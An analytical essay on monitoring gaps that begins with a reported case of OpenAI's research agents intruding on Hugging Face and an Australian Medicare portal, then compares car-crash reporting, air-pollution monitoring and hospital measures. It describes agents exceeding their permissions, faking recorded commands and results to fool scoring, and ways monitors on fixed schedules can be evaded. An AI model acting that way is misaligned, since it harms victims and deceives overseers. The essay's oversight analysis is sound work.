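The 54-day gap was a monitoring failure like the others, and OpenAI closed it as Anthropic did in its later searches, by reviewing old records after something else had gone wrong. Nobody has shown that acting on the May sighting would have prevented the access. Some of OpenAI's research tasks allowed limited web browsing, so this agent may have had permission to be online.

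The 30-day delay is harder to excuse. On 1 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, and did not mention the incident. OpenAI eventually gave notice by emailing a public mailbox for reporting security flaws. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a digest of press coverage, relays OpenAI's explanation that it wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account. The company accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its technical report on Hugging Face, published on 26 August, after the discovery, does not mention Australia. The report had a narrower subject, but anyone who used it to count OpenAI's incidents would have undercounted them.

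Australian agencies had also failed to notice the breach before the email arrived, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an inquiry would look at why government systems had not detected it.

### What METR and Redwood Research could check

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July. Almost all of their data dated from 7 July or later, and they saw only one transcript from before OpenAI rebuilt the server. (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the period as 7 to 13 July, which is close to what they covered in practice.)

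The May sighting and the alert of 19 July therefore fell outside the review. The June alert fell within the review's dates, but the agreement excluded questions about how well OpenAI's safeguards and investigation had worked. The reviewers did not see the technical report before publication and had no mandate to check it. Their work is good evidence of how the agents behaved, but the account of who at OpenAI knew what, and when, comes only from OpenAI.

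OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the review except its scope and terms. It cut some details of how the research model was trained and limited the reviewers to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The reviewers state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also say they worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outside reviewers. They say this influenced some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

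The reviewers measured how much they were missing, which cannot be done from OpenAI's published coverage figure. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The reviewers also had a copy of the message board, so they picked messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, they could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and traced about a quarter. It then supplied a much larger set of transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that the agents in it wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. Without the message board to check against, the reviewers might have based their report on a quarter of the evidence.

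The two reports appear to disagree about tampering. OpenAI writes that it observed agents trying to falsify their actions, but that none of these attempts affected the logs its monitors read. The outside reviewers found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their set, in which agents had faked some of the recorded commands or results. These were small and obvious tests, and the agents wanted to fool the automated scoring rather than people. OpenAI may keep separate logs that the agents did not touch. If it does not, its monitors would be reading records that the agents can partly rewrite.

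The reviewers had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to analyse it. They found no sign that it lied to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed.

### What the victim's detection shows

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. An indicator of harmful incidents caused by OpenAI's agents would have stood at zero that day, even though the attack was already over. OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned activity on its own systems, and the company says that activity played no part in the Hugging Face compromise. If the agents had not touched OpenAI's systems that day, the company might have learned about the attack from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already found the name of OpenAI's server.

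Reports from victims can be used to estimate the sensitivity of a developer's monitoring, by much the same method the reviewers used on the message board. Suppose victims report ten intrusions in a year and the developer had already found four of them. Its monitoring then catches roughly 40% of intrusions. If it found 20 in total, the true number would be about 50. The estimated total will usually be too low, because large, noisy attacks are easier for both victims and developers to notice, which inflates the overlap.

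In one public case, a victim noticed an attack by OpenAI's agents before the company did. One case is too few to estimate how often this happens, but it rules out the assumption that OpenAI's monitors would catch an attack of that size. Victims' reports are also an unreliable way to find smaller incidents. Hugging Face is a technology company with its own investigators, whereas the Australian government did not notice the access to its website for 84 days.

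### Strategic ignorance or poor organisation

The staff who handled the warnings in May and June failed in how they responded to what they had learned, not by choosing ignorance. Disorganisation explains most of this failure. Different teams held different pieces of information, they had no clear rule for when to escalate, and responders fixed the technical problem in front of them.

The absence of chain-of-thought monitors on the tests is a better candidate for strategic ignorance. OpenAI could have used these monitors, and did use them on coding agents, but no published record shows that anyone suspected what they would find and preferred not to know. Cost and habit are enough to explain their absence. After the incident became public, OpenAI extended its monitoring, paused some training and let outsiders read more than 1,000 transcripts, which a company trying to stay ignorant would be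 unlikely to do.

Poor organisation can still be convenient for a company's leaders, even if nobody designed it to be. Stopping a test loses time and may delay a release, and a leader who never hears about a warning doesn't have to decide whether to stop. The company therefore has less reason to fix the arrangement than if missed warnings hurt it. In August, OpenAI could plausibly say that it had not understood the problem. It has since written rules for escalation, so it could not plausibly say so again, and a similar failure under those rules would be much stronger evidence of motive.

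The Medicare delay is a separate matter, because OpenAI knew about the breach from August onwards. To its credit, it told the government, which had not noticed the breach, but it did so a month late. Whether Altman himself knew when he met Marles is not public.

The on-call staff's notes from 27 June would show whether they weighed the downsides of stopping the test against what they had seen, or mistook the alert for a normal result of a hacking test. Those notes may become public, because Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the intrusion and other states have told it to preserve documents.

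## Crash reports from cars with driver assistance

Since 2021, carmakers in the United States have had to report serious crashes involving automated driving to the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), within days of learning of them. By comparison, OpenAI took 30 days to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had got into a government website. NHTSA publishes the crash reports, so anyone can count them by maker, but the counts are hard to compare because only some makers' cars transmit data after a crash.

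### Who has to report, and when

NHTSA served its Standing General Order on 108 companies on 29 June 2021, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order covers Level 2 driver assistance and automated driving systems. Level 2 systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steer and control speed while the driver has to keep watching the road. Automated driving systems do all the driving, at least in some conditions. A company must report a crash if the outcome was serious enough and the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash.

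At first, companies had to report a crash within one day of learning of it and send an update on the tenth day (Hogan Lovells, *NHTSA issues Standing General Order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS*, 2021). NHTSA (2021) soon decided to allow five days for crashes that set off an airbag or left a car needing a tow. The changes that took effect in May 2023 included a five-day deadline for less serious crashes (Walters and Watkins, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, 2023).

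NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, gives companies five days to report any serious crash. It also narrowed the definition of a serious crash for cars with driver assistance to one that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or sets off an airbag. A crash no longer counts just because a car was towed, unless the car has an automated driving system. A carmaker's crash count could therefore have fallen in the summer of 2025 without any change in its cars.

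NHTSA also dropped a rule requiring companies to file a report every month even if they had nothing new. This saves paperwork, but a month without a report could now mean that there were no crashes, that nobody at the company heard of any, or that somebody forgot to file.

### How a maker learns of a crash

The five days start when the company has "notice" of the crash. NHTSA defines notice as information from any source and in any form, whether or not the company has verified it. The order's examples include vehicle data, crash reports, press coverage, customer complaints and lawsuits. The company cannot delay its report by saying it is still investigating. But the order does not require it to build a data link into its cars or to search for crashes it has not heard about.

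Some carmakers, including Tesla, collect telematics, meaning data that a car transmits automatically over a mobile network. Tesla can therefore learn of a crash almost at once. Most of the other makers that NHTSA questioned about their Level 2 systems rely mainly on customers who file a claim. Such a maker does not learn of a crash if the owner never contacts it. If the owner does contact it but doesn't mention that the assistance was on, the crash may not be counted.

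NHTSA warns in its guide to the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that a maker with advanced telemetry may report more crashes than one without, "simply due to the latter’s reliance on conventional crash reporting processes". NHTSA also does not require companies to state how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for each maker from the reports alone.

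Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, found that Tesla had filed about 85% of all Level 2 reports, nearly 4,000 crashes. He believes that Tesla drivers cover more miles with driver assistance than any other maker's, and accepts that a higher total is not necessarily a problem. He is more worried that the monthly count keeps reaching new records. More driving, better data collection or more dangerous software could explain the rise. The narrower 2025 definition should have lowered the count.

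### The crashes Tesla's data links missed

Tesla's data is also far from complete. NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021 and reviewed 956 crashes in which it was initially alleged to be in use. In December 2023, Tesla recalled every car with Autopilot because the system did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 and published its findings in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

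NHTSA found that Tesla did not know about some Autopilot crashes, including severe ones. A car can transmit its data only if it has a mobile signal and the crash has not damaged its antenna. Tesla also received data mostly from crashes that set off an airbag, a seat-belt pre-tensioner or the mechanism that lifts the bonnet to protect a pedestrian. In NHTSA's national crash data for 2021, airbags deployed in only 18% of the crashes that police recorded.

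The table illustrates how much this could matter, using 1,000 police-reported crashes with Autopilot in use and assuming that Tesla learns only of those in which an airbag deploys. The 18% figure covers all makes of car, but Autopilot crashes may be more violent than average because drivers often use it at highway speed, so the table also includes a higher share. Another version assumes that one data transmission in ten fails.

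| Share of crashes with an airbag deployment | Share of those that the car transmits | Crashes Tesla hears of, out of 1,000 | True total as a multiple of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 100% | 180 | 5.6 |
| 18% | 90% | 162 | 6.2 |
| 40% | 100% | 400 | 2.5 |
| 40% | 90% | 360 | 2.8 |

The real shortfall is probably smaller than the first two rows suggest, because pre-tensioners can fire when airbags do not, and Tesla also hears of crashes from customers, the press and lawyers. But some crashes are never reported to the police, so the 1,000 does not include them. The order does not require Tesla to report most of the missing crashes, but it does cover those in which a car knocks down a cyclist, or a passenger goes to hospital, without any device firing. Tesla's data links could easily miss these.

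Now suppose another maker's cars are exactly as safe and also crash 1,000 times, but have no data links. If one owner in 20 complains and mentions the driver assistance, that maker hears of 50 crashes. Tesla would report 180 and look 3.6 times as dangerous. Its monitoring would miss 82% of crashes but still be much better than the other maker's.

NHTSA found a defect without a complete count of crashes. For 109 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit something in its path, the agency had enough data to measure how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. In 59 of them, it was five seconds or more. Drivers who had that long and still crashed were probably not watching the road, and this inference doesn't depend on how many other crashes went unrecorded. Incomplete reports can therefore show that a problem exists, but they are a poor guide to how common it is or which maker has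 it worst.

### Crash rates per mile

Dividing crashes by miles driven corrects for the size of a fleet but not for missing crashes. According to NHTSA, Tesla typically publishes its crash rates as miles driven per pyrotechnic deployment. These rates can be fairly compared with others measured the same way, but comparing them with a national rate for all police-reported crashes is misleading. For example, a car with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles would have an airbag crash about every 2.8 million miles if airbags deployed in 18% of its police-reported crashes. Counting only the airbag crashes would make the same car look 5.6 times safer.

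Missing data also affects the crash count and the mileage differently. Tesla's cars report both over the same link. A car that loses its antenna in a collision has presumably already sent most of its miles, so the rate includes those miles but not the crash.

NHTSA once calculated that airbag crashes per mile in Teslas fell by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot. Critics disputed the figure in *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim*. NHTSA had compared the rates before and after the installation, but only about a third of the cars had any mileage from before it, so the "before" rate came from a different and smaller group of cars than the "after" rate.

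### Late and missing reports

In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla because many of its crash reports had arrived several months or more after the crash (NHTSA, 2025). Most were due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. Tesla filed many of the late reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. It attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

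The letter that followed in September, NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), lists 123 late reports, or about 3% of the total that Lambert counted a year later. Tesla had listed its source for some of them as an "Internal Data Process Review", which suggests that it found those crashes by going back through its own records, as Anthropic later did with its tests. NHTSA asked for a history of outages in the databases that Tesla searches for crashes, and about faulty communication modules in the cars. Either problem could have lowered the count for reasons unrelated to driving.

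A list of late reports cannot include crashes that Tesla never reported. NHTSA had received information about customers who told Tesla of crashes with Autopilot or Full Self-Driving (FSD, its more advanced assistance system) in use, but Tesla may never have reported those crashes to the agency. NHTSA asked Tesla to list any such cases since August 2021. Failing to report these crashes would be more serious than a gap in telematics, because a customer's complaint counts as notice and Tesla would have had a duty to report the crash.

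A Tesla using FSD was in a fatal crash on 28 November 2023, but Tesla did not report it until 27 June 2024. The next day, Tesla began work on an update to the software that detects when glare or dust is blinding the cameras. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) does not give the reason for the delay or the date Tesla learned of the crash. If Tesla learned of it only in June, the gap in its data probably delayed a safety improvement by about seven months. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes that NHTSA was examining.

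Tesla, which has filed by far the most reports of any maker, also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying FSD crashes consistently. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting, and in March 2026 it moved the investigation to a more detailed stage.

Outsiders cannot judge how much Tesla's monitoring has improved. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its audit answers secret permanently, including how it identifies and investigates crashes. It argued that competitors would benefit and that "nefarious actors" could use the material to smear its brand. Software details may well deserve protection, but the share of crashes that Tesla's data links capture does not obviously need it.

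Tesla also withholds most of the information the public would need to learn from individual reports. Lambert found that Tesla had redacted the crash description in 99.9% of its reports, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota had redacted almost none. NHTSA lets companies claim confidentiality for the description, the software version and whether the car was on a road the system was designed for, but tells them to keep the claims narrow. The agency still receives the full text. Lambert is trying to get around the redactions by matching the remaining details, such as the city, month and time, to local press reports of fatal crashes.

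### Whether makers prefer not to know

The order gives makers a reason to avoid learning about crashes, because a late report can bring a penalty of up to $27,874 a day and a crash the company never hears about brings none. Learning about crashes can also lead to an investigation. NHTSA opened its inquiry into FSD and poor visibility, which covers about 2.4 million Teslas, because of crash reports under the order. A maker that relied on customer claims might have reported too few similar crashes for anyone to notice a pattern.

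None of this shows that any carmaker left out data links to avoid learning about crashes. Data links cost money, and many carmakers handled crashes through customer claims long before NHTSA issued the order. Tesla built a system that produces far more reports than its rivals' systems, which a company trying to stay ignorant would not do. Some of its reports were late, but Tesla says it has fixed the fault that delayed them. In its letter, NHTSA asks what caused the delays and does not accuse Tesla of holding reports back. If Tesla had customer complaints on file and chose not to report them, that would be concealment rather than strategic ignorance, because the company would already have known about the crashes.

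### Models that run on other companies' computers

A developer that serves a model through its own app is in roughly Tesla's position, because every request passes through its systems. It can choose to look for problems, though it may still miss a great deal. When a cloud company sells the same model, the developer depends on what the cloud company passes on. With Anthropic's new monitoring system on Amazon's and Google's platforms, that may be only an alert and some metadata, like a signal that an airbag has fired without the video of the crash. If a reseller passed on nothing, the developer would have to wait for complaints, as most carmakers do.

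Developers who release open-weight AI models get even less information than carmakers without telematics, who still have dealers, warranty claims and owners who want their cars repaired. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. The developer receives no requests, logs or alerts, and usually has no list of users. It hears of misuse mainly from researchers, journalists, police or victims.

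Suppose two developers each have 1,000 harmful conversations a month on their models. The first serves all its traffic itself and detects half of them, so it counts 500. The second has 300 on its own service and detects half, which gives 150. Another 200 go through a reseller that passes on one in ten, which adds 20, and the other 500 happen on downloaded copies, which add none. The second developer counts 170 in total and appears almost three times as safe, though its monitoring of its own service could be excellent and its figure for that service accurate.

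Developers release open weights for many reasons, and losing track of misuse may be only a side effect. A low count of misuse on the developer's own service does not show that the model is safe wherever it runs. People who want to misuse a model have a good reason to choose a copy that nobody monitors, so the developer's own traffic is likely to understate the problem.

Police record car crashes regardless of who made the car. NHTSA used those records to find that airbags deploy in 18% of crashes, which helped it judge how much Tesla's data links might miss. Language models have no comparable record of misuse. Someone who receives a fraudulent email usually cannot tell whether a model wrote it, let alone which one, so nobody has an independent total against which to check a developer's count of fraudulent emails written with its model.

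Parts of the order would still work for AI systems. Its definition of notice includes press reports and lawsuits, so the developer of an open model would have something to report even without logs. Companies must also state on NHTSA's form how they learned of each crash. If AI developers had to do the same for incidents, a regulator could separate the cases a developer's own monitors found from those that outsiders brought to the developer. A developer whose reports all came from outsiders would stand out, even if it reported few incidents.

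## Evidence from outside AI: air monitors, hospital scans and a laboratory game

In the cases so far, outsiders have mostly had to guess how much a company missed and why it did not look. NHTSA could do a little better with cars because police keep their own crash records. In a few other fields, researchers could independently find out what the official count left out, and they have measured effects that the AI cases only suggest.

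### Air monitors that stop on bad days

The US Clean Air Act limits outdoor pollution but leaves state and local governments to measure it. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses their readings to decide which counties comply. A failing county is expensive for its state, which must draw up a plan to clean the air. Factories there may have to fit costly equipment, and new plants must use the cleanest technology whatever the price. But the EPA typically lets a monitor miss up to 25% of its scheduled readings in a quarter, and ignores the missing days when judging compliance. In many states the agency that runs the monitors also forecasts the pollution, so it knows when a bad day is coming.

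Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors stop recording on those days. Local authorities issue a public alert when they forecast unhealthy air, and each alert is a dated record of what they expected. If monitors broke down at random, they would miss no more readings around alerts than at other times. (The figures below come from the working paper. A journal published the study in May 2026.)

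The paper starts with an air monitor on the roof of a Jersey City fire station. In September 2013, associates of New Jersey's governor, Chris Christie, closed lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge as political revenge, causing huge traffic jams for five days. The monitor stopped reporting at about the same time. A campaign group, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, asked for an investigation. Its press release, *Who Turned off Air Pollution Monitor During Bridge Closure?*, put the outage at two and a half days, starting the night before the closure. Mu and colleagues put it at 13 days, from 6 to 18 September, the longest since the state installed the monitor about a decade earlier.

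The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction. According to the blog EnviroPolitics, the agency's regional administrator also said that the state had run the monitor within the rules and that the air had not exceeded health standards. If the longer dates are right, the monitor stopped three days before the lanes closed, which makes hiding the traffic jam's pollution a less likely motive. The monitor's operators would have needed to know about the plot in advance, and nobody has shown that they did.

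A single outage cannot settle the question, so the researchers examined how the same monitor behaved around 21 alerts between 2007 and 2014:

1. For each alert, they noted whether the monitor produced a reading on each of the 30 days before and after it.
2. They averaged the results across all 21 alerts, to get the share of readings captured on each day relative to an alert.
3. They compared the seven days centred on the alert with the days between 11 and 30 days away from it.
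4. They repeated the calculation 5,000 times with 21 randomly chosen dates in place of the real alerts, to see how often chance alone would produce so large a difference.

The monitor normally captured 88% of its readings. In the seven days around an alert it captured 10.1 percentage points fewer, and on the alert day and the day before it captured 28.6 points fewer. At that rate, it would have missed eight or nine readings on 21 alert days, instead of the usual two or three. Random dates produced a difference as large as the seven-day one only 1.4% of the time.

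Mu and colleagues then ran the test on 1,359 monitors in 167 counties and flagged 159 (11.7%), when chance alone would have flagged about 68. Nearly all of the excess came from monitors that recorded less around alerts. After a stricter correction for testing so many monitors at once, about 71 monitors (5.2%) still stood out. About 60% of the flagged monitors were in 14 metropolitan areas, which the paper treats as clusters. The table compares four of those areas with two others that had many monitors.

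| Metropolitan area | Monitors tested | Monitors flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 86 | 23 | 27% |
| Houston | 49 | 12 | 24% |
| Fresno | 32 | 6 | 19% |
| Los Angeles | 72 | 4 | 6% |
| Philadelphia | 51 | 2 | 4% |
| Chicago | 29 | 1 | 3% |

Los Angeles probably does not belong among the 14, since chance alone would flag three or four of its 72 monitors. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for Phoenix and Houston.

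### Innocent explanations for the gaps

Mu and colleagues showed their results to EPA officials, who suggested that local agencies were taking monitors offline for maintenance before a pollution episode so that they would work properly during it. That could explain why readings began to drop out a few days before the alert, but not why the most readings were missing on the alert day itself, when the monitors should have been back in service.

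Bad weather might both break the equipment and trap pollution. To check this, the researchers trained several machine-learning models to predict missing readings from the weather, but none did better than always guessing that the monitor had worked. High pollution is also unlikely to overload a monitor, because the fine-particle monitors can read at least 200 micrograms per cubic metre and over 99% of daily readings were below 100. Failed quality checks probably don't explain the gaps either. When a monitor fails a check, the agency throws out all the readings back to the last successful one, which would leave a much longer gap than those in the study.

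The best evidence of motive is the location of the flagged monitors. A monitor was 6.6 percentage points more likely to be flagged if its county had broken the federal standards at some point in the study period. Among those counties, the pattern appeared mostly where cutting pollution was expensive, which equipment failures would not explain. The test cannot identify who switched off a monitor, or whether anyone did so on purpose at a particular site. The EPA officials preferred to call the flagged data "different" rather than wrong, and agreed that it was worth telling the agencies concerned.

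The gaps also concealed pollution. Mu and colleagues used readings from other monitors within 20 miles to fill in the missing ones. By their estimate, fine particles exceeded 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the level of the annual standard, on about 23% of the flagged monitors' missing days. At monitors that were not flagged, estimated pollution on missing days was similar to pollution on recorded days.

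The AI cases lack evidence like this. It is circumstantial, but it rests on many repeated decisions and does not depend on a leaked message. It also partly answers McGoey's point that nobody knows how common strategic ignorance is. In this field, roughly nine in ten monitors showed no sign of it, even though the rules gave every agency the opportunity.

### Testing the timing of an AI developer's gaps

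An AI regulator could run the same test if it had the dates on which a developer's classifiers were down, its logs were incomplete or its sampling rate fell. Instead of air quality alerts, the regulator could use days when the developer had reason to expect trouble, such as when it launched a more capable model, someone published a new jailbreak or its own staff raised a warning.

The regulator would have far fewer events to work with. Suppose a developer launches five models in a year and its monitor is down on 12% of all days. Outages at two of the launches would look bad, but two or more would happen by chance about 11% of the time. Three or more would happen by chance only about 1.4% of the time. Launches also strain a company's computers, so an outage then may not be deliberate. The regulator would have to collect several years of events or combine several developers, and combining developers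 could hide a single offender.

The EPA also knows which readings are missing, because every monitor has a schedule. A developer that decides from week to week how much traffic to examine has no such schedule. It would have to commit to a level of monitoring before a shortfall could count as a gap.

Mu and colleagues also use a simple model to explain why gaps pay. An agency pays something for each reading it takes, a fine that grows with the number of violations it reports, and a penalty that grows with the number of missing days. It will report everything only if this condition holds:

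penalty for the first missing day ≥ cost of taking the reading + fine for the last violation reported

Since the EPA ignores missing days up to a generous limit, the left side is close to zero. The agency's best strategy is then to report violations only when it has run out of clean days. Real agencies behave better than the model predicts, or far more monitors would have been flagged.

Under the EPA's Acid Rain Program, by contrast, if a power station records less than 90% of its hourly sulphur dioxide emissions, the agency fills the gaps with the highest value from the previous 720 hours. A gap therefore costs the plant more than almost any true reading would. Plants recorded about 99.4% of their data between 2015 and 2019.

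A regulator could do something similar for AI. Suppose a developer examines 8 million of its 10 million conversations and confirms 40 cases of misuse, or five per million. If its worst recent month had 12 per million, the regulator would apply that rate to the 2 million unexamined conversations, adding 24 cases for a total of 64. This would also penalise a developer whose customers have good reasons for zero data retention, although the penalty would reflect uncertainty about that traffic and need not imply blame. A developer whose monitor rarely recognises misuse would receive only a small penalty, because its worst month would also show few cases.

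### Satellite readings on unmonitored days

Pollution records can also mislead even when every monitor runs on schedule. Many monitors for airborne particles operate only one day in six, because that costs about $21,000 a year per site, compared with about $41,000 for daily monitoring. The EPA publishes the calendar for the coming year, so a factory or a city can look up which days the monitors will run.

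Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used 13 years of satellite data to check the air on the other five days. At around 10:30 each morning, the satellite measures how much sunlight is blocked by particles in the column of air above each square of about 10 by 10 kilometres. These measurements are cruder than those from a ground monitor, but they don't depend on the EPA's monitoring schedule.

Around sites with the one-in-six schedule, the satellite detected 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days. The five unmonitored days did not differ from one another. Hardly anything else that affects air quality runs on a six-day cycle, which makes the comparison convincing. The difference disappeared when a monitor closed, and there was none around sites that monitored every day.

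The average difference of 1.6% is small, about the same as that between weekdays and weekends. But in the cases that matter most, when a county's recent pollution had come close to the legal limit, the difference was over 7%. It was almost zero after a spell of clean air. Zou also found that authorities were 10% more likely to issue public warnings on monitored days. Those warnings ask people to cut back on polluting activities such as driving, so local governments may have been helping to clean the air on those days.

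People who misuse AI models could evade a monitor in the same way if they worked out that it examines only certain channels or runs its scans at fixed times. The EPA chose a regular cycle partly because random monitoring would have been harder to administer. Random checks do not pose this difficulty in software, so a developer can choose which accounts to examine at random and without notice. It would then catch a proportionate share of attackers, even those who understood the system well.

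The satellite is harder to replace, because a regulator would need a record of misuse that the developer does not control and that covers both monitored and unmonitored traffic. The message board that OpenAI's agents used was such a record for METR and Redwood, who could use it to check whether the transcripts they had been given were complete. The transcripts that business customers keep in their own cloud accounts might also work. A regulator could ask a sample of those customers to run a standard scan and report only the totals, then compare the result with what the developer had found. A thief using a customer's stolen key would not know about the scan, although the customer would.

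Outside monitors may not stay independent either. In China, the central government transferred air monitoring stations from local governments to private firms it had selected. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that local governments then bought more from the firms assigned to monitor them. Slides for the paper report that a firm's chance of winning such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, compared with a base rate of 12.5%. After the contracts, reported fine-particle pollution fell by 6%, but satellite measurements showed no change.

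Nothing suggests that free access to OpenAI's models swayed the reviewers who studied its agents. But a regulator that relies on outside evaluators should probably ask what other business they do with the developer, including any that starts after the evaluation.

### Hospitals that scan more patients

Better monitoring can make an organisation look worse even as its conduct improves. Gray, Shadbegian and Wolverton (2026), in *Evidence of How Electronic Reporting and Automated Auditing Affects Regulatory Compliance*, studied a programme that introduced electronic reporting and automated audits for polluting facilities. The facilities' reports became more complete and their discharges fell, but they also reported more violations, so the programme would have looked like a failure to anyone who saw only the violations.

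American hospitals have the same problem with blood clots in the veins (venous thromboembolism). After surgery, such a clot can travel to the lungs and kill the patient. Hospitals give patients preventive treatment and use scans to find clots that form anyway. An official quality measure, PSI-12, counts the clots recorded after surgery, and a hospital with a high rate appears to give poor care.

*Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) examined whether a hospital's count of blood clots depended on how hard it looked for them. According to HealthDay, the study used claims that 2,786 hospitals had sent to Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, covering 954,926 surgical discharges. The claims recorded both clots and scans. MDedge reports that the hospitals that scanned least diagnosed 5.0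 clots per 1,000 discharges, while those that scanned most diagnosed 13.5.

Scans may not be the whole reason for this difference. Doctors scan patients who have symptoms, so a hospital with more clots will order more scans. A second finding in the study makes it less likely that extra clots are the main explanation. Hospitals with higher quality scores gave more of their patients preventive treatment, yet had worse clot rates after adjustment for how ill their patients were. If the clot rate measured care, good prevention should have lowered it. An editorial in the same journal, quoted by MDedge, warns that many patients may have received preventive treatment they did not need, though, so a high prevention score is also an imperfect sign of good care.

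The average hospital in the study also had only about 343 of these discharges, so it would record fewer than two clots at the lower rate and between four and five at the higher one. A few extra scans could easily move it from one group to the other.

Bilimoria and colleagues concluded that the bias made the measure less useful to hospitals trying to improve and to patients choosing a hospital. In Northwestern Memorial HealthCare's press release, *Study Finds Publicly Reported Hospital Quality Rankings for Blood Clot Rates May Mislead Patients* (2013), Bilimoria said that hospitals still had to be measured on preventing clots and that his team was working on a solution. The release also says that hospitals "like Northwestern Memorial" should get credit for finding clots. Northwestern Memorial had an interest in the conclusion, although it was not the source of the Medicare data.

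The measure initially survived the criticism. A year later, Ju, Chung and colleagues (2014) noted in *Association between hospital imaging use and venous thromboembolism events rates based on clinical data* that clot rates were public and that programmes used them to set hospitals' pay. Chung, Ju and colleagues (2015) wrote in *Postoperative Venous Thromboembolism Outcomes Measure* that several studies had by then found the bias, but researchers had paid less attention to how often it put a hospital in the wrong category.

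### What the hospital measure means for ranking developers

If the whole difference between 5.0 and 13.5 is due to scanning, a hospital that scans a lot would need to have 63% fewer clots than one that scans little just to report the same rate. Few hospitals could improve that much, and scanning less would be far easier.

A developer that monitors thoroughly would be in the same position if a regulator or a newspaper ranked it against one that barely monitors. If its monitoring found 2.7 times as large a share of misuse as a rival's did, it would need to have 63% less misuse than the rival for their counts to match. Once contracts or fines depend on the ranking, its managers have a reason to monitor less, even if none of them set out to hide anything. The developer also has less reason than a hospital to keep looking, because a scan that finds a clot helps the hospital's own patient, while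 the victim of AI misuse is usually a stranger to the developer.

The researchers discovered the bias because Medicare's claims recorded scans as well as clots. An AI regulator could collect equivalent figures, such as the share of traffic examined, the hours human reviewers worked and the number of flags they read. Adjusting for these figures is harder with AI developers. The researchers could sort 2,786 hospitals into groups of hundreds by how much they scanned, but only a dozen or so companies develop the most capable AI models, and they differ in many other ways. Comparisons within one developer would work better, for example between two channels with similar customers but different coverage, or between the months before and after a change in coverage.

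A regulator could also base its rankings on harm that comes to light whether or not the developer looks for it, as hospital deaths do. The intrusion at Hugging Face is an example, since the victim noticed it first. Such events are too rare for a monthly indicator, but ranking developers on them would not penalize close monitoring.

### A game in which players could avoid the facts

*Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) tests strategic ignorance in individuals in a laboratory. It directly studies what goes on in the mind of somebody who chooses not to look, which the air monitors and hospital scans don't show.

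In the basic version, one player chose between two payouts. Option A gave the player $6 and a stranger $1, while option B gave each of them $5. Only 26% of players chose option A.

In the second version, players saw their own payments of $6 and $5 but not the stranger's. They knew that the stranger's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or reversed. If they were reversed, A gave the stranger $5 and B gave $1, so A was better for both people. Before choosing, a player could click a button to find out which it was, for free.

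About 44% of the players did not click. When the payments were the same as in the basic version, roughly six players in ten chose A, more than twice the share in the basic version. Many people who would have been fair if they had seen the facts therefore took the money when they could avoid seeing them. Only about 50 people made choices across the two versions, so the exact shares are not reliable.

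Later work has confirmed the effect but suggests it is weaker than it first appeared. *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences* (Grossman, 2014) found that 45% of players stayed ignorant in the original set-up, where ignorance was the default. When players had to click either to learn the facts or to decline them, 25% declined. When the facts would appear unless a player clicked to avoid them, only 3% avoided them. Inertia therefore explains much of the original result. The 25% are better evidence that some people prefer not to know, because declining the facts took as much effort as learning them.

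The meta-analysis *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 56 comparisons from such experiments, with 6,531 participants. On average, 40% of participants avoided information they could easily have had. Unselfish choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when they received it automatically. The pattern is consistent with people wanting an excuse to be selfish while still thinking well of themselves, though laziness and inattention probably account for some of it.

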